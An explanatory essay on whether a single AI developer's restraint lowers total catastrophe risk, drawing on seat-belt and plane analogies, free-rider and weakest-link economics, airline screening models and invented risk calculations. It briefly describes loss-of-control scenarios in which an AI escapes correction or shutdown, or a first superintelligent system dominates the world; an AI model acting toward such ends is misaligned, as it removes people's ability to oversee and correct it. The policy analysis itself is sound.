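# Personal precautions and shared risk: why one developer's caution may not make AI safer

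## What do analogies with personal precautions assume?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field, and the heads of several AI companies, take seriously the possibility that AI could kill everyone. They worry about loss of control, in which developers build a system more capable than any person, its goals turn out to differ from human ones, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

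People who want AI development to slow down or stop often use personal-precaution analogies. They point out that a sensible person wears a seat belt, stays off an aeroplane that its own engineers distrust, and does not play with a loaded revolver. They argue that, for the same reason, people should not build machines that might kill them.

A company that gives up AI does not lower the total risk of a catastrophe as simply as a driver who buckles up lowers her own risk, because AI has many developers. The total risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at all, whoever causes it, and anyone who fears a catastrophe should care about it. The frontier developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable models of the day, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. If one developer or state practices unilateral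 abstention, which means stopping or slowing down regardless of what the others do, the others may carry on.

### The analogy in use

Analogies with personal precautions often involve a plane. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) told readers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane see a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone aboard, then asked, "Would you still board?" The campaign group PauseAI uses a test flight in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes researchers who speak calmly of a 10% chance of doom, and adds that in ordinary life "almost nobody would tolerate that risk" from a plane or a drug.

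Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. He lists differences between the two cases, including that nobody knows the odds for AI and that the stakes are far larger, and he thinks they make the duty of restraint stronger. None of these differences concerns other developers. Later in the essay, he accepts "someone else will" as one reason why companies press on, but not as an excuse for doing so.

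Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote a standard AI textbook, complained in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. A person can decline to board a plane without anyone else's agreement, but Russell believes that the head of every main AI company wants to disarm and cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the chief executive.

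### Four conditions behind one premise

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI is a serious danger.
2. A prudent person avoids a danger of that kind.
3. With AI, we are in that person's position.
4. So we should hold back.

Whether advanced AI is really so dangerous is a large dispute of its own. Suppose that it is, and suppose that prudent people do avoid such things. The conclusion still depends on the claim that we are in the prudent person's position, and that claim holds only if four further things are true:

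- The chooser controls the risk.
- Refusing removes the risk and does not hand it to someone else.
- The choice does not lead others to behave more dangerously.
- There is one chooser, not many.

A seat belt satisfies the assumptions behind analogies with personal precautions. A driver cannot prevent every collision, but whether she goes through the windscreen depends largely on whether she wears her seat belt, which only she decides. Wearing it does not shift her risk to people in other cars. Other drivers can hardly see the belt, so they have no reason to drive worse because of it. Millions of people make the same choice, but each decides about their own risk.

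Refusing to board a plane also works as a personal precaution, because a passenger who turns back at the gate saves himself even though the plane takes off with everyone else. His decision would not protect him if he were going to be on board either way, and everyone is in that position if an AI system beyond human control can kill people who never built or used one.

A single frontier developer controls only its own models, and a catastrophe that began with a rival's model would kill its staff along with everyone else. If it stops, its customers, investors and engineers can move to a competitor, and the work can continue there. A party's replaceability is the extent to which others would do what it declines to do, and it can range from none to complete. Russell's remark implies that a frontier developer's replaceability is high, but this is an informed judgement about incentives rather than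 a measurement.

How the others would react is also open. A rival might speed up to seize a lead that has suddenly come within reach. It might instead relax, because nobody is pulling away from it any more, or it might follow the example. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, makes a related point in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time: whether it makes sense to rush depends, among other things, on how much the danger rises if further parties pick up speed, and on how others respond. So the failure of the conditions does not prove that a company should keep building. It means that nobody can read the answer off the case of the prudent passenger. (How the sums come out is a matter of risk arithmetic.)

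An episode from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, shows that a person can avoid contributing to a risk without reducing the total much. Some of the physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before anyone had done the calculation, Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the project if the probability came out above three in a million. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts his threshold with the much higher risks that heads of AI companies have acknowledged. His threshold was impressively serious, but if a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, it would do so whether a German or an American team set it off. Leaving would have ensured that Compton did not start the fire himself. It could have lowered the total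 risk only by stopping or delaying the work, or by persuading the people who remained, and their enemies, to stop as well.

A state is better placed than a company to reduce the risk, because it can forbid the work to everyone on its territory, so engineers who leave one firm cannot continue at another firm there. How much a ban achieves depends on the state. Häggström wants strict regulation first in the United States, because the leading companies are there, and binding international agreements shortly after. A ban in a country without a frontier developer would remove almost none of the risk. Even the United States does not control the whole risk, so it faces the same problem as a company that holds back, which is that others can continue the work. The philosopher Tim Juvshik points out in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* that if the United States regulated AI research, China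 and Japan could continue their own programmes, and that the dangers do not stay in the country where a system originates.

### Who is "we"?

Much of the analogy's persuasive force comes from the word "we", which can mean one developer, one country or humanity as a whole. If it means humanity, all four conditions hold, because there is no one else to shift the risk to or provoke, and no one else who could build the technology. For OpenAI or the United States, whether each condition holds is a factual question with an uncertain answer.

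An argument goes wrong when "we" changes meaning partway through. "Humanity would be wise to stop, so this company should stop" skips a step. So does the reply that stopping is pointless for everybody because one company's stopping would achieve little. Grace notices the same change of meaning among people who want to go faster. She says that when they worry someone less responsible will get there first unless "we" sprint, they usually mean researchers in the West, or even the staff of one laboratory.

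The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the clearest account of humanity as a single chooser. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Ord proposes to look at "humanity itself as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", and to examine its character as one would a person's, asking whether it is prudent or patient. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes this passage. Ord calls such traits civilizational virtues and vices, and he leaves open whether they matter morally in themselves or only help to diagnose a weakness.

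*We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom* (Ord, 2020) compares humanity to a teenager, old enough to get into trouble but too young to have thought much about it. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours has existed for about 200,000. Ord estimates that, scaled to a human life, a four-year election cycle lasts about four hours, so a visionary who thinks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. He calls humanity "massively imprudent" and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all causes together, at about one in six. Like Russell, he compares the risk to Russian roulette, but Russell describes a few companies pointing the revolver at everyone, while Ord describes humanity pointing it at its own head and able to choose to put it down.

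Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, concedes that "humanity is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply about what to do, constantly compete with one another, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He still takes the perspective of humanity as a whole, because the same is true of every collective and people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He uses this perspective to ask what people could achieve if they acted together and what responsibilities they share. He also says the comparison between humanity and a teenager fails in one respect, because humanity has no guardian to steer it away from dangers it does not yet understand.

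This defence seems right about judgement, since one can call humanity reckless just as one can call a company reckless. Advising humanity is harder because no institution can act on the advice for the whole species, whereas a company has a board whose decisions bind the staff and a country has a government that can pass laws. Anders Sandberg, whose paper examines whether a civilisation can have virtues, argues that it makes sense to speak of humanity's collective agency. But he grants that it is debatable whether the world is now coordinated enough to count as a single civilisation, and suggests that one may come into existence later.

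Sandberg also distinguishes two ways a group might have a virtue. A group might be prudent because most of its members are, or because of how its institutions, culture and individual actions combine. In the second sense, a world of prudent people can still be imprudent. His example is climate change, which nobody really wants and no individual can cause.

### How prudent choices add up to an imprudent one

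Economists have a few terms for this gap, which can be explained with Juvshik's example of a city subway. The numbers here are invented. A town of 100 people wants a subway line. Every $10 a resident contributes produces $30 worth of better transport, which benefits all residents equally, so each gains 30 cents.

One resident's contribution produces $30 of benefit, of which $29.70 goes to her neighbours. That is an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser. The subway is a public good, something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. If all 100 residents pay $10, each gets $30 and comes out $20 ahead. But a resident who keeps her $10 while the other 99 pay comes out $29.70 ahead. She is free-riding, or benefiting from what others paid for without contributing. If nobody pays, there is no subway, and a resident who gave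 $10 alone would lose $9.70, so nobody starts. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Every resident has acted prudently, but each is $20 worse off than if everyone had paid.

In a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh applies this reasoning to survival. He writes M for the effort that someone makes to reduce the risk of extinction, and his central claim is

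MSB(M) > MPB(M)

The left side is the marginal social benefit, or what the world gains from a little more effort. The right side is the marginal private benefit, or what the party making the effort gains. In the subway town, these are $30 and 30 cents. If one country makes AI safer, every country benefits but that country's taxpayers pay for it, so each government has reason to hope another will go first. Leigh adds that most of the people with a stake in survival are not yet born and cannot pay anyone to protect them.

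His model also covers what companies choose to build. In it, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. Companies have strong reasons to add capability, because it brings profit or strategic advantage. Their reasons to add defences are weaker, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and later generations. Grace makes the same point by noting that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people but can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved.

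Juvshik calls AI itself a public good. That is doubtful by the usual definition, because a company can exclude anyone who doesn't pay for its model. A low risk of catastrophe fits the definition much better, because no one can provide it to some people and withhold it from the rest.

A driver who wears a seat belt bears a small inconvenience and gets nearly all the protection, so self-interest is reason enough to wear it. A developer that holds back bears the whole burden but shares the safety with eight billion people. Its leaders have some selfish reason for care, since they would also die in a catastrophe, but their personal stake is far smaller than the world's.

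Externalities explain why a developer may not want to hold back, but even a generous developer's restraint may not help. A resident who pays for the subway alone loses money, but the town still gets $30 worth of transport. If a developer stops alone, a competitor may take over the work, leaving the world no better off. In that respect, AI could be a harder case than the subway.

Towns do build subways, usually by taxing everyone. The resident who sensibly keeps her $10 when contributing is voluntary will also vote for a $10 tax on all 100 residents, because the tax leaves her $20 better off. Ord sees the same solution for states. He writes, as quoted in a Daily Caller News Foundation commentary, that multilateral action works by "replacing a reliance on countries' altruism with a reliance on their prudence".

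## Which everyday risks are shared, and is AI more like them?

Ordinary life also contains risks that one person's care cannot remove. A tenant can install a sprinkler and still lose her home to a fire that starts downstairs, and someone who keeps his own computer clean can catch a virus from a colleague on the same network. Air travel, which people often cite when they argue from personal prudence, carries such risks too. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. Somebody had checked in the suitcase containing it at Malta, and the suitcase travelled through Frankfurt to the Pan Am flight in London without being inspected at either airport. Even if Pan Am had searched every bag that its own passengers checked in, the bomb would still have got aboard.

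### Two airlines and one bomb

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled this problem with two airlines. Each decides whether to buy a system for screening the bags it checks in, at a cost of c. An airline without the system has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on one of its own planes, causing a loss of L. The system removes that risk completely, but it doesn't screen bags that arrive from the other airline, because there is no time to check those between flights. If the other airline does not screen, a bomb arrives by that route with probability q. The loss is L whether one bomb explodes or two.

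Suppose that p is 0.1, q is 0.2, L is 1,000 and c is 95. (Nobody would fly at these odds, but they keep the sums simple.) Each airline then expects the following costs, counting both the price of screening and the average loss from bombs:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| This airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

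Screening costs 95 and is worth buying if the other airline also screens, because it then prevents an expected loss of pL, or 100. If the other airline does not screen, screening prevents an expected loss of only pL(1 − q), or 80, because one time in five a bomb from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway.

So there are two equilibria. Either both airlines screen and pay 95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. Neither airline is being reckless in the bad equilibrium, because screening alone would raise its expected costs from 280 to 295. The good equilibrium is just as stable. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, in an account of this work, notes that once every flat in a building has a sprinkler, nobody has a reason to take one out.

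Whether the airlines buy screening depends on its price. Below 80, each would buy it whatever the other did. At 150, neither would buy it even if the other already had, although both would rather pay 150 than lose 280. Trust between the airlines would not help at that price, so someone would have to require them to buy screening or pay them to do it.

The effect of adding more parties depends on how the harm spreads. A bomb can explode only once, so if there are many airlines and none of them screens, each receives only a small share of any other airline's dangerous bags. With the numbers above, screening is worth 80 to an airline with one careless partner and about 82 to an airline with thousands. A computer virus is worse because it can infect every machine on a network. Protecting one computer is worth pL(1 − q)^k, where k is the number of unprotected computers around it. This is 80 with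 one unprotected neighbour, 41 with four and 13 with nine, and it approaches zero as k grows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents in finance, where one poorly protected agent raises the risk for its neighbours and separate decisions produce too little security.

A loss of control would spread more like the virus than the bomb, because an AI that had killed one company's staff could still kill other people. In the worst case, where one developer's failure kills everybody, q is as large as p. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe and could remove that chance by taking care, while nine rivals each run the same risk and take no care. There is a 61% chance that at least one rival kills the developer's staff anyway, so its care is worth 39 to it, compared with 100 if it had no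 rivals. A developer's selfish reason to be careful therefore gets weaker as the rest of the industry gets more dangerous.

The developer's own loss is only part of the damage, of course. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two AI developers in which ruin costs each of them D, whether or not it deployed anything. Deployment costs I and goes well with probability π. If the winner takes everything, a leader who thinks only of itself should deploy once the prize is worth more than

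[I + (1 − π)D] / π

Someone who cares about both developers would count the ruin twice, and so would wait until the prize was worth more than

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

With I at 10, D at 100 and π at 0.9, the two thresholds are about 22 and 33, so a prize of 25 would justify the gamble for the leader but not for the pair. The thresholds differ even though the leader has fully counted its own chance of ruin, and the gap would widen if the calculation included everyone else who might die.

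The airline model is less helpful about unilateral abstention, because an airline that screens its bags keeps flying and does not send passengers to the careless carrier. A developer that stops sends its customers elsewhere, which makes it more like a household that installs a burglar alarm. In Kunreuther and Heal's version, a burglar picks one of n identical houses at random, so each has a 1/n chance of being the target. If one household puts up a visible alarm, he chooses among the others, and their chance rises to 1/(n − 1). In a street of ten, the other nine households' risk rises from 10% to about 11%, and there is still one burglary. A developer that stops may likewise shift the danger elsewhere, but it is worse off than the household with the alarm because stopping does not make it safe.

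### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer noticed that people who study public goods usually assume that contributions add up, as they do when residents pay for a subway. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other ways in which individual efforts can combine. So there are three rules:

- **Sum.** The total effort counts. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country does not emit slows climate change a little, whoever else is emitting.
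- **Weakest link.** The smallest effort counts. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of dike, the sea comes in at the lowest one.
- **Best shot.** The largest effort counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, it has saved all the others, and their failed attempts do not matter.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short of the ideal by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) later found the same ordering in experiments. This makes sense because nobody can free-ride on a neighbour's dike when a gap in their own lets the water in, whereas everyone can hope that someone else will launch the rocket at the asteroid.

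Varian points out in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the least motivated party sets the standard in a weakest-link problem, because no one has a reason to build higher than the person who cares least or finds building most expensive. If the parties differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer might build lower than anyone already there. Under the sum rule, adding parties makes the system more reliable.

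Varian also finds that if one party builds its dike first, where the others can see it, they will match it up to the height they find worthwhile, and the group reaches its best equilibrium. Under the sum rule, by contrast, an early contribution lets the others contribute less. Whether a careful developer's example leads its rivals to take more care or less may therefore depend on which rule AI safety follows.

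AI Impacts (2016), a research group, gave a mixed answer, using a classification by the economist Scott Barrett. It treated the technical problem of building a safe superintelligent system as a best-shot problem like asteroid defence, since one successful solution might serve everyone. It put the job of stopping governments from seizing the benefits for themselves under "mutual restraint", alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons. (It was imagining governments in charge of development, not the companies that lead it now.)

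A safety discovery helps everyone only if its owner shares it and the other developers use it. The owner may not want to share it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that some safety work also makes systems more capable, which gives countries a reason to keep it private. Finding a solution may therefore be a best-shot problem, but applying it is closer to a weakest-link problem because it depends on every developer, including the one least inclined to bother.

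If any one developer can cause a catastrophe, the weakest link is the closest of Hirshleifer's three rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that one company's strong security gives limited protection against misuse if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. The island's dikes are a more extreme case, because raising the second-lowest dike achieves nothing. Each AI developer adds its own risk of a catastrophe to the total, so even the most careful one can do some good by reducing its risk, though less than a reckless developer would by halving a large one.

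One possibility falls outside all three rules. AI Impacts thought that the first superintelligent system, or the people controlling it, might gain an unprecedented ability to shape the world. If that is right, and if such a system could stop others from building dangerous ones, what matters is how careful the first developer to finish is. Careful developers would then protect everyone, but only if they finished first. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry that dike-builders do not have.

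### Vaccination and the free rider

Infectious disease is a shared risk in which other people's precautions make one's own less worthwhile. A person whose neighbours have all had a flu jab has less reason to get one, because there is hardly anyone to catch flu from, whereas a tenant has more reason to install a sprinkler if all the neighbours have one. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that universal vaccination is not an equilibrium if the vaccine protects completely and people can catch the disease only from one another. Universal refusal is not an equilibrium either if the vaccine is cheap enough and the disease bad enough. When all these conditions hold, some people get vaccinated and others don't, even if everyone is identical.

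An invented example shows how far a town's vaccination rate might fall short of the best level. Suppose that flu costs each patient $500, and that an unvaccinated person's chance of catching it is 20% multiplied by the share of the town that is unvaccinated. If nobody is vaccinated, going without the jab costs each person $100 on average. The jab costs $40 in time and side effects, so people will keep getting it until 60% of the town is vaccinated, when going without also costs $40. The average cost per person would be lowest at 80%, but the additional people free-ride because the jab would save each of them less than $40, and most of the benefit would go to their neighbours.

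Juvshik applied the free-rider problem to a proposal to slow AI down. On 22 March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Nobody could enforce the pause. Juvshik argued that a company that kept training would pull ahead of those that stopped and still benefit from the safer AI their restraint had made possible.

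Juvshik compared this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the United Nations cannot enforce. If the European Union and China cut their emissions, the United States and India could keep polluting and still benefit. He therefore wanted enforceable rules, with regulators who could impose heavy fines or shut down experiments, and criminal charges in extreme cases.

He is right that a developer would be tempted to keep training while its rivals pause, but it is less clear that it would get a free ride. A person who skips the flu jab gets protection from neighbours who had it. A developer that trains through a pause avoids the risks its rivals would have created, but it still faces the risk from its own system. If nobody can control that system, its rivals' restraint won't keep it safe. Each country's emissions add to climate change, so European cuts do some good whatever India does,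 but one determined free rider in AI could undo everyone else's restraint.

That makes free-riding in AI more dangerous than in Juvshik's examples, but perhaps also less attractive. The resident who avoids paying for the subway is certain to gain, whereas a developer that presses on gains only if it survives. If its leaders understood that risk, they might not want to free-ride.

Some developers may not be free riders. An airline that skips screening only because its partner does is not taking advantage of anyone. Enforceable rules would help that airline, but a believable promise from its partner to screen might help too. Fines matter more if each developer would carry on even when it was sure everyone else had stopped. Juvshik says regulation is often the only alternative when trust and goodwill run out. He shows that there is a strong incentive to abuse them in AI, but not that they have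 run out.

### Thin ice and wooden horses

Katja Grace suggested in Time that developing AI is more like standing in a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks the ice might break if he sprints, then decides, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

This is a much better picture of AI than the passenger at the departure gate. Many people are choosing, and one person's sprint can drown those who stand still and may lead others to sprint too. The picture also explains how people who all think of themselves as careful could end up running. The sprinter cares about the danger, but he thinks that Bob will run anyway and that Bob is clumsier.

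In an ordinary arms race, the side that gets ahead can win. Grace argues that with AI, the winner might be the AI itself, so rushing could be a mistake even for someone who cares only about himself. That depends on how dangerous AI is, which the developers disagree about, but her argument is a useful correction to the idea that racing must be the selfish choice.

When a developer stops, its engineers and investors may join its rivals. The ice analogy leaves this out. Someone who stands still takes some strain off the ice without making Bob heavier, so restraint always lowers the total risk. The analogy would be more accurate if the people who stood still handed their luggage to the runners.

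Grace's scenario also assumes that everyone can cross safely by walking and that the riches will still be there for the last to arrive. Both assumptions make patience look better. Elsewhere in the essay, she treats them as open questions, asking how much safer going slower would be and whether coming second would mean a small loss or a disaster. Coming second could be very bad for a company that would lose its customers and funding.

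Grace later used two examples to answer people who told her that AI must be a race because everyone was racing. In the first, chess champions play furiously at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, which doesn't make it a chess tournament. In the second, rival cities each rush to haul an enormous wooden horse through their own gates before the others do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the other cities' hurry doesn't show that a sensible city should hurry too.

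The horse analogy is an excellent argument against copying one's rivals, but a reader of the post pointed out a serious flaw in it as a picture of shared risk. If a rival city pulls in a horse full of soldiers, the soldiers sack that city and leave yours alone. A city that leaves its own horse outside has removed the danger of being sacked from within, so the precaution protects whoever takes it, nearly as a seat belt does. The only remaining danger is that a rival's horse contains treasure, which would make the rival stronger.

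The reader proposed putting all the competitors in the same city, each pulling a horse into a different district. This fits a loss of control far better, because soldiers from any horse could burn down the whole city. Leaving your own horse outside would no longer save you, but there would be one fewer horse that might be full of soldiers.

Another reader concluded too quickly that the only rational choices were to compete as hard as possible or to find a way of stopping the whole game. If your rival's horse is coming in regardless, bringing in a second one may double the number of chances for disaster. Competing would make sense only if getting your horse in first made the rival's less likely to arrive, or less dangerous when it did, and if your horse was really safer than his, as each district will be inclined to believe about its own.

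### Fire codes and airline safety

Sprinklers raise the same problem as baggage screening, and many cities address it with building codes. A city has good reason to require sprinklers when each owner would benefit if everyone had them but no owner wants to go first. Kunreuther and Heal add that a building's collapse can cause losses to people who do not own it, and owners may ignore those losses when they decide what to spend. Courts do not always hold the person responsible liable for such losses. They quote an American ruling that someone who carelessly started a fire owed damages to the owner of the building where it began, but not to the owners of buildings it spread to.

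Fire codes are a useful model for AI because they require precautions from everyone instead of leaving safety to the most cautious household. A tenant who installs a sprinkler also gives her neighbours more reason to install their own, and she does not push the fire into the flat next door. A fire code can tell owners how to build because engineers know what puts out a fire, but regulators have no equally reliable device that they could order every frontier developer to install.

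The damage from a fire is also limited. The insurance agent for Heal's building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts, damages two floors above through smoke and flames, and damages two below through the water used to put it out. A tenant therefore needs to worry about only a few nearby flats, however tall the building is, and her sprinkler is still worth having. An AI catastrophe that could kill everyone would have no such limit. AI developers also have no equivalent of a city council with authority over all of them, because some are in the United States and others are in China.

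Airline safety grew from local and national worries about particular carriers into international systems for certifying aircraft and running airlines, according to Blomquist and colleagues. They think AI safety might follow a similar path, with national rules as the building blocks. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether the airlines are on time and "haven't had a crash in who knows how long" (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Los Angeles Times, September 2026).

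Airline passengers almost never weigh the odds and refuse to board, as the prudent passenger does in the usual analogy. They board without inspecting anything because manufacturers, airlines and regulators have already done the safety work. Their safety comes from that system much more than from their own caution. Used this way, the analogy supports building a similar system for AI, and it gives a single company no particular reason to halt its own development.

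Companies might even make more money under such a system. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry, with its competitors bearing most of the cost. A rule that forced everyone to take more care could therefore raise expected profits by preventing an accident that turned the public against AI. The paper compares such an accident to the one at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, in 1979. Airlines have a similar interest in their rivals' maintenance, since a crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether.

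Aviation regulators had accidents to learn from. A crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and investigators can then find the cause and stop other aircraft with the same fault from flying. Regulators could also learn from smaller AI accidents, but rules to prevent one that killed everyone would have to work before anyone had seen it happen. AI regulators would also know far less about what they were certifying than aviation regulators do. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press, which wrote the Los Angeles Times article, that developers still need "scientifically valid" ways of testing their models, and that regulation would be weaker without them.

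Airlines can also protect themselves from a careless partner. El Al screened the bags that arrived from other carriers when no other airline did, and Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines with good security could refuse bags from those without it. This would protect the airlines with good security and give the careless ones, which would lose passengers, a reason to improve. A careful AI developer can refuse to do business with a reckless one, which might put some pressure on it. But refusing would not protect the careful developer from the consequences if the reckless one loses control of its system.

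## Does total risk fall when one developer stops?

A careful developer cannot make itself safe by stopping, but it might make the world a little safer. Whether it does depends partly on how the risks from different developers combine.

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are each trying to build an AI far more capable than any person. Alder is careful, and its project has a 5% chance of ending in a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance is 10% for Birch's project and 20% for Cedar's. These numbers are also invented, but they are enough to show that the same decision to stop can lower the total risk or raise it.

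### Two ways to add up the risk

Suppose that all three companies will eventually finish their projects, and that any one of their systems could kill everyone, even if the other two turn out well. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving all three projects is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68.4%, so the total risk is 31.6%.

If Alder stops, only the risks from Birch and Cedar remain, and the total risk falls to 28%. If Cedar stops instead, it falls to 14.5%. The total falls whichever developer stops, but Alder's exit lowers it by less than Alder's own 5% risk, because in some of the cases where Alder would have caused a catastrophe, Birch or Cedar causes one anyway.

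Now suppose that only the first company to succeed matters, because its system will be powerful enough to decide everyone's future. If the company can control the system, it can use it to keep the other projects from doing harm. If it can't, everyone dies. Alder has a 50% chance of finishing first, Birch 30% and Cedar 20%. The total risk is the average of the three companies' risks, weighted by those chances:

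(0.5 × 5%) + (0.3 × 10%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 9.5%

If Alder leaves and the others keep their relative chances, Birch has a 60% chance of finishing first and Cedar 40%. The total risk rises to 14%. If Cedar leaves instead, the total risk falls to about 6.9%.

| | Every project is a separate danger | Only the first to succeed matters |
|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| Alder (5%) stops | 28.0% | 14.0% |
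| Birch (10%) stops | 24.0% | 9.3% |
| Cedar (20%) stops | 14.5% | 6.9% |

When only the winner matters, a company's leaving lowers the total risk only if the company is more dangerous than the field as a whole. Birch's risk of 10% is barely above the total of 9.5%, so its leaving makes almost no difference. If all its rivals were at 30%, a company with a 15% chance of killing everyone would raise the total risk by leaving.

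Cedar should stop under either way of adding up the risk. The two methods give different answers only for companies that are safer than their rivals, and those are the companies most likely to consider stopping.

The 14% figure assumes that Birch and Cedar stay exactly as dangerous after Alder leaves. If Alder's exit made each of them about a third safer, Birch's risk would be 6.8% and Cedar's 13.6%, and the total would return to 9.5%. Any further improvement would make the exit worthwhile. That is a lot to expect from one company's departure, but it isn't absurd if Birch and Cedar were cutting corners mainly to keep up with Alder.

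### Does the first success end the danger?

To choose between the two columns, one has to know whether a successful AI project protects people from the projects that come after it.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that being first is decisive only if there is a single critical threshold. The atomic bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city, but when the country built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only a little less stealthy. AI would be like the atomic bomb if, beyond some point, a system could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became impossible to close.

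According to the post, however, a developer whose system went from slightly superhuman to godlike overnight would have no chance to fix the system's faults along the way and would probably lose control of it. The sudden jump that would make finishing first decisive would therefore also make Alder's 5% hard to believe. If all three companies were almost certain to lose control, it would hardly matter which finished first.

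*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives further reasons to doubt that one developer's success would end the danger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) A developer might need to be far ahead before it could dominate the others, and states could close the gap by stealing its model. Even if the first AGI behaves well, a more powerful successor might not, or someone might misuse the technology years later. Misuse is a particular worry because a company that could stop every other project in the world would have enormous power over everyone else.

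A success could still make later projects safer without giving anyone that much power. If Alder had a well-behaved system that was better at research than any human scientist, the system might work out how to make Birch's and Cedar's systems safe too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two rival countries that both stop posing a danger as soon as one of them has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes this rather than deriving it, and for Alder's success to have the same effect, Birch and Cedar would have to adopt whatever its system discovered.

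Someone unsure whether the first success ends the danger can weight the two columns by how likely each seems. Alder's exit raises the total risk by 4.5 percentage points if it does and lowers it by 3.6 if it doesn't. With these numbers, Alder should expect its exit to raise the total risk if it puts the chance that the first success ends the danger above about 44%. Two people who agree about how dangerous every company is could still disagree about whether Alder should stop, because they could differ on that chance.

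### Time, staff, copying and signals

Both calculations account for who builds the technology but not when. If Alder was ahead, the first dangerous system may arrive later without it, and safety researchers could use the extra time. In Gan's model, each month of safety research makes every later system about 8% less dangerous, so cutting the risk by a third takes just under five months. For Alder's exit to leave total risk unchanged when only the winner matters, Birch and Cedar would have to finish about five months later than they otherwise would and use what the researchers had learned.

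Gan chose the 8% rate to match a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which strict safety rules would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The rate is an assumption rather than a measurement, but the calculation shows why a delay of a few months could matter.

A company that pauses and later resumes may lose part of the time it gained. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that the supply of computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the company reaches later milestones faster once it resumes. Timing matters between countries too. Gan finds that some rules that make the leading country's own development safer raise worldwide risk, because they slow that development late in the process, when the follower can catch up and build an equally dangerous system.

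The total risk also depends on where Alder's staff and investors go. Suppose they start a new company as risky as Birch. If every project is a separate danger, the total risk becomes 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80), or 35.2%, which is higher than before Alder stopped. So although removing a project lowers the total in this calculation, Alder's exit can raise it if its people carry on elsewhere with less care. They might instead take their careful habits to Cedar and make it safer. Any estimate of how much of a departing company's money would follow its engineers is a guess.

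Rivals may also have been copying Alder, in which case its exit would slow them down. Copying also affects how the risks combine. If Birch and Cedar use Alder's methods, a flaw in those methods could make all three systems fail together, so the risks would no longer be independent. In the extreme case, any flaw serious enough to make Alder's system fail would make Birch's and Cedar's fail too. The total risk would then be Cedar's 20%, and Alder's exit would not change it.

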